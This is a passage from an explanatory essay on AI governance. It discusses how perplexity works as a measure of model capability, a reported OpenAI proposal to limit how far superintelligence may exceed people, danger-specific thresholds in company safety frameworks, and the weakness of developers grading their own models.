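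Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/8. The first treats it as one token and has a perplexity of 8. The second splits it into three, gives each a probability of 1/2, and has a perplexity of 2, though both predicted the word equally well. Mint's *Explained* notes that the scores are useful for comparing models that are tested on the same data and divide text into tokens the same way. OpenAI measured its models on its internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Pachocki hopes developers will find ways to compare their models once they are open about their scores.

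It is also hard to predict a model's abilities from its perplexity. Pachocki admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what the next ones will be. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, calling it "a natural metric to track".

In the post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. For the first threshold, the test should be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

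Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post leaves open where the first limit lies, who would check that companies keep to it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't settle where the first limit lies, because he offers it as a forecast of new abilities, not a limit. Neither text gives a human score on the same data, so it is unclear how perplexity could show how far a model had gone beyond people. NDTV Profit reports that Altman himself called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

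OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that the most capable projects would eventually need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The 2026 post calls for shared standards but does not say who would do the inspecting. If each company measured its own models' perplexity on its own private text, the limit would depend on self-grading as much as Altman's placement of o1 did.

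### Thresholds for named dangers

Companies already have thresholds that require them to act, and these don't depend on a definition of AGI. Many have published safety frameworks with thresholds that "will trigger concrete safety-focused actions", according to a draft report on frontier AI commissioned in California and quoted in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. Each threshold concerns a particular danger, such as the hacking ability that led OpenAI to restrict Astra.

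A specific danger is easier to test for than general intelligence, and identifying it helps the developer choose a remedy. If a model can write working attacks on software, the developer can limit who uses it for that purpose and tighten security around the model. A developer who knew only that the model was a Competent AGI, or had a log-perplexity of 0.7, would not know which of its abilities to restrict.

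However, such a threshold can't detect a danger that nobody has thought of. This is the best argument for adding a general measure like perplexity, since Pachocki warns that the next models may have abilities that "we may not be testing for". A sharp fall in perplexity could prompt a developer to look for new dangers before releasing a model, and the developer could then use specific tests to decide what to do about any it found. OpenAI's proposal allows this because it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

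Self-grading is also a problem when the levels are defined by a specific danger. According to the AI Explained presenter, OpenAI's framework in 2024 ruled out deploying a system whose risk was "high" or "critical", and even training a critical one. Two years later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and released it with restrictions. The release may be consistent with the earlier commitment if the restrictions lower the remaining risk. But OpenAI wrote the categories, rated Astra, and judged whether its own safeguards were sufficient.

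Aguilera Briones compared these arrangements as they stood in 2026. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its framework, with advice from an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons for changing the rules. Anthropic also certifies its own models, though it keeps a public record of revisions and says it aims to bring in independent reviewers. In 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in their contract to give outside experts the power to reject a declaration of AGI. They did so to settle who owed money to whom, and neither safety framework gave outsiders a comparable power over judgements about danger.
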